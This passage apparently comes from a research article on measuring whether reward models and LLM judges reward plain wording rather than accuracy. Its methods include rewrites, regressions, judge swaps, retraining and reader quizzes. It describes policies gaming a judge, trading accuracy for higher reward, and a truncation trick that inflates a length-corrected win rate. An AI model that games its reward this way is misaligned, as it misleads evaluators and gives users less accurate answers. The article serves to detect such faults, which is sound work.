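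The method's estimate is right on average if the unrequested changes follow the same pattern in both directions and affect the score equally whichever style the answer is in. Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

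Plain wording may violate the first assumption, because a model can drop a qualification such as "over 26 weeks" when it simplifies an answer, and a later technical rewrite is unlikely to restore it. If the original was technical, both rewrites lack the qualification and the comparison remains fair. If the original was plain, the model drops the qualification in the last rewrite, so only the plain version lacks it. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their jargon pairs in this second order. Researchers should report results for the two kinds of originals separately and read the pairs if the results differ.

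When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length and complexity than the simple comparison of averages did. One of the models came from the OffsetBias project, which had tried to remove several biases, including a preference for length, from an earlier reward model. The double rewrites suggest that the project reduced the length preference less than it seemed to, and that the new model may penalize complex answers. Correcting for length might therefore create a preference for simpler text.

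The procedure is cheap; rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. Researchers can also run it with the same question asked once by a patient and once by a cardiologist. If plain wording raises the score by the same amount both times, the score isn't adjusted for the reader.

### Crossing wording with accuracy

To test whether a scorer would accept a false answer because it is plainly written, researchers need four versions of each answer, with a true and a false claim each written in the same two wordings. Pairs that differ only in wording can't test this. The error should be the same in both wordings and should not affect the style. In an answer about exercise, for example, researchers could change the recommended 150 minutes a week to 50.

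Suppose a scorer gives these average scores, which are invented:

| | True (150 minutes) | False (50 minutes) | Bonus for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Technical wording | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Bonus for plain wording | 0.10 | 0.12 | |

On average, truth adds 0.19 and plain wording adds 0.11. A technical truth still beats a plain falsehood, by 0.70 to 0.62. Starting from the technical falsehood at 0.50, plain wording would have to add more than 0.20 to overtake the technical truth. In general, a plain falsehood wins when

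bonus for plain wording in false answers > bonus for truth in technical answers

Here the two bonuses are 0.12 and 0.20, so the scorer passes on average, but results will vary by question. If the gap between the technical truth and the plain falsehood is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the falsehood would score higher on about one question in five.

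The reward can also favor less accurate answers even if no falsehood ever beats a truth. Suppose 90% of a policy's technical answers are true. Their average score is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.68. If a share q of its plain answers is true, their average score is

0.80q + 0.62(1 − q) = 0.62 + 0.18q

This equals 0.68 when q is one third. So if the policy could write plainly only by getting more facts wrong, it would still earn more reward from plain answers as long as more than a third of them were true. There is no such trade-off if the policy can write plainly without losing accuracy, so researchers also need to measure whether it can.

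The result depends on which errors the researchers choose. A judge may notice a wrong number but overlook a missing qualification, and a rubric that omits the weekly amount of exercise may not reward an answer for getting it right. The test should therefore include several kinds of error, especially those that simplification tends to cause.

### Statistical control for style

A leaderboard can't rewrite answers that people have already compared, but it can estimate the effect of style with a regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They fitted the equation

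probability that the model's answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(model term + length term + instruction term))

The model term represents the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term depends on the difference in length and levels off when that difference is large. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if the model term is 0.2, the length term 0.6 and the instruction term 0, the estimated chance of winning is 69%, which falls to 55% when the length term is set to zero.

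The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

They also found a way to inflate the corrected win rate. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The win rate was 3.7% without the correction but 25.9% with it, because the regression counted the failures as an effect of short length when the cause was missing content. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

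Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, applies a similar correction to people's votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They measure length relative to the two answers combined:

length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. Length had the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

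Other versions adjust for different features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) adds the emotional tone of answers, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. None of these features measures vocabulary, so researchers would have to add a term for word frequency or reading grade to test the effect of plain wording.

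A single style term may not suit every kind of question. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, estimated from Arena votes that people value linguistic complexity in answers about mathematics and coding but dislike it in most practical advice. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard because style had different effects there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

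The main objection to these corrections is that they may remove real benefits along with the bias. Hu (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects judges' choices through the amount of information in an answer, so adjusting for length could take credit away from an answer for being more informative. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same problem, since working through a question step by step could make an answer both longer and better. Similarly, if models that write plainly also explain more accurately, adjusting for plain wording would remove some of the credit for accuracy.

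If the plainer answers in a set of pairs are also more accurate, a regression on the judge's choices will give wording some of the credit for accuracy. Researchers can partly correct for this by fitting the same regression to people's votes on the same pairs, since that estimate will also include some credit for accuracy. A much larger wording term for the judge would then suggest that it gives style more weight than people do. But the judge's term could also be larger because people may be worse at noticing accuracy, and their votes don't show what they understood.

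### Changing the judge or the criteria

When a judge scores answers against a rubric, researchers can change the judge and the criteria separately. If plain wording raises the score by 0.10 with one judge but has no effect with another using the same rubric, the criteria alone can't explain the increase. To test the rubric instead, researchers can keep the judge and switch to criteria that weren't used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge gave opposite results for coverage and appropriateness, so the difference must come from the criteria.

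Growing disagreement between judges can also show that a policy has learned to satisfy one of them. A judge from the same family as the training judge accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterward.

If the judge marks each criterion separately, researchers can calculate how much each one contributes to the wording bonus. Suppose the invented scores come from the exercise rubric introduced at the start, in which the language criterion has a weight of 0.3 out of 3.6. If every plain answer meets this criterion and every technical answer fails it, it adds 0.083 to the plain answers' scores. The bonus for true answers is 0.10, so the other 0.017 must come from content criteria, which should receive the same marks in either wording. For false answers, the remainder is 0.037. These remainders mean that either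 the judge's marks for content depend on style or the rewriting changed the content.

Hiding the rubric from a judge can expose faults that no criterion covers, such as padding, but a judge without a rubric still has biases. Two judges with similar training may share these biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that a score is right.

A judge's preferences mean little if it can't do the task, so researchers should first check that it scores the true version above the false one when both have the same wording. Nik Khah and Bahreini did a similar check when they first tested their judges on scrambled stories.

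### Telling plain from familiar

A bonus for plain wording may really be a bonus for familiar phrases. To test this, researchers can collect several plain and several technical versions of each answer and measure how predictable each version is to a language model unrelated to the judge. They then compare the judge's scores only between plain and technical versions that are about equally predictable. If the bonus disappears, familiarity probably explains it.

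Matching must also include quality, because unpredictable text is often worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to hold quality constant statistically, using each judge's own choice of the better story. When OLMo-2's base model judged which story was more creative, the slope was −0.096, meaning that it favored the more predictable story. Adjusting for the model's own choices of the better story reduced the slope to −0.022. The model may have been responding mostly to quality, or those choices may already have reflected a preference for predictable text. The adjustment can't distinguish these explanations, so an independent measure of quality is necessary.

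### Retraining without the wording criterion

A language model may not learn all of its reward model's preferences. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's response to a feature will affect a language model trained on its scores. The direct test is to train two copies of the same starting model on the same questions with the same judge, but include the wording criterion for only one copy. Researchers should repeat both training runs with different random seeds, then compare the answers' accuracy, length, word frequency and reading grade.

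Removing the language criterion from the exercise rubric also makes each remaining criterion count for 9% more, because the total weight falls from 3.6 to 3.3. The original GRPO formula cancels this increase, but Dr. GRPO does not, so researchers using it should keep dividing by 3.6.

Suppose training lowers the average answer from reading grade 12 to grade 9 with the criterion in the reward, but only to grade 11 without it. The criterion then accounts for two of the three grades, provided that repeated runs with the same reward differ by much less than two grades. The remaining grade must have another cause, such as the judge's marks on the other criteria or a drift toward familiar phrases that happen to be plain.

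Before retraining, researchers can use a calculation that takes less compute to check whether retraining is likely to be worthwhile. They can take the marks from an earlier training run, recalculate the rewards without the wording criterion and count how many answers' advantages change sign. If few do, the criterion had little direct influence on which answers that run reinforced, although small effects can accumulate.

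Xie and colleagues removed parts of a rubric to see how much the judge's accuracy fell. They also propose two measures for each criterion. Coverage is how often the criterion favors one answer when the judge uses it alone, and precision is how often that choice matches people's. A wording criterion with high coverage and low precision would influence many comparisons and often favor the answer people didn't choose.

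Retraining a model without a scoring criterion can show whether that criterion caused a shift in wording, but not whether the shift was desirable. A justified preference for clear language would also disappear if researchers removed the criterion that rewarded it.

### Quizzing the readers

A comprehension test is the only test here that measures clarity directly. People read the model's answers, then answer questions about them. The researchers write the questions before they know which version of an answer scores higher. The questions should cover the main facts and any conditions on them, and readers should be able to reply that the text doesn't say. Each reader gets a randomly chosen version. Another group answers the questions without reading anything, which shows how much people already knew.

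Experts and laypeople need separate results. Suppose the true versions from the invented example produce these quiz scores:

| Readers | Plain wording (% correct) | Technical wording (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 82 | 70 | +12 |
| Experts | 91 | 92 | −1 |

If 200 people read each version and each answered one question, the 95% confidence interval for laypeople would run from about 4 to 20 points in favor of plain wording. For experts, the interval would run from 6 points against plain wording to 4 points in favor. Plain wording therefore helps laypeople, which justifies some preference for it when they ask the questions. Experts show no measurable gain, so the bonus of 0.10 appears to be a scoring artefact for their questions.

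Combining the groups would hide this difference. With these figures, the combined average would favor plain wording if more than 1 in 13 readers were laypeople.

The bonus could still be too large for laypeople. If the designers meant a 10-point gain in comprehension to justify a bonus of 0.05, a 12-point gain would justify 0.06, and the remaining 0.04 of a 0.10 bonus would be an artefact. Rubrics rarely include such a conversion rate, so it is usually hard to say how large the bonus should be.

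Better comprehension cannot justify the bonus of 0.12 for false answers, because a reader who more easily understands the false claim that 50 minutes of exercise a week is enough is more likely to act on it. Researchers who quiz people on false versions should therefore mark the replies against the facts, not the text.

Readers' ratings can't replace a comprehension quiz, because people can feel more confident without understanding more. Quizzes are too slow to score every answer during training, but a developer could quiz readers on answers to a sample of questions and use the results to decide how much weight to give plain wording for each audience.

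### From results to a verdict

The table shows how to interpret the results together when a plain version scores higher than a technical version that makes the same claims.

| Same rubric, different judge | Same judge, no wording criterion | Versions equally predictable | Quiz with the intended readers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | Any result | Any result | They understand the plain version better | Clarity |
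| Bonus remains | Bonus disappears | Bonus remains | No improvement | Rubric fault |
| Bonus disappears | Bonus remains | Bonus remains | No improvement | Judge fault |
| Bonus may remain | Bonus remains | Bonus disappears | No improvement | Familiarity |

Only the quiz can justify the preference for simpler wording. The other tests show where the preference comes from, which matters because the remedies differ. A developer can rewrite a faulty criterion or replace a faulty judge. If the judge prefers familiar text, replacing the judge may not help, because other judges may share that fault. The second column doesn't apply to a reward model, which has no criteria to remove.

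Real results will often be mixed. In the invented example, the language criterion accounts for 0.083 of the 0.10 bonus, so the main fault for experts is in the rubric. The criterion requires language that a general reader can follow, whoever asked the question. Changing it to "language that suits the person asking" would fix most of the problem, provided the judge can tell who is asking. The other 0.017 may be due to a fault in the judge, which the new criterion wouldn't correct.

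Plain wording can help readers and still raise the reward so much that a policy scores higher by sacrificing accuracy for it. The four-version test is therefore necessary whatever the quiz shows.

### When a simpler word means something else

All these tests assume that researchers can change the wording of an answer without changing its content, but often they can't fully separate the two. "High blood pressure" is plainer than "hypertension", but a person can have high blood pressure briefly after a fright without having hypertension, which doctors usually diagnose from repeated readings. A judge that gives "hypertension" a higher score may be rewarding a more exact claim.

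Testing sentence structure separately from vocabulary avoids much of the risk that simplifying an answer will also change its meaning. Splitting a long sentence or moving an interrupting clause to the end usually leaves the claim intact. For vocabulary, researchers can add a version that keeps the technical term and explains it, such as "You have hypertension, which means that your blood pressure stays too high." This version is longer, so they have to allow for any effect of length.

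Experts can also compare the claims in each pair without seeing the scores and mark the pairs in which the meaning has changed. If plain wording raises the score about as much in the unmarked pairs as in the marked ones, changes in meaning probably don't explain the increase.

The rewriting instructions need the same care. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer measures a different feature from asking for one with additional information. Similarly, "use common words" and "explain this to a child" would test different kinds of plain wording. Some texts have no natural counterpart. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". A plain version of an exact dosing schedule could be just as artificial, and researchers should leave such answers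 out.

Some differences in meaning will remain, so the tests will measure the combined effect of simpler words and whatever those words add or leave out. This combined measure is still useful for designing a reward, because a policy that learns to write plainly will make the same kinds of changes. The quiz can detect what readers lose only if its questions cover it. If no question covers whether one high reading is enough for a diagnosis, an answer that blurs the difference between high blood pressure and hypertension can still get a perfect score.
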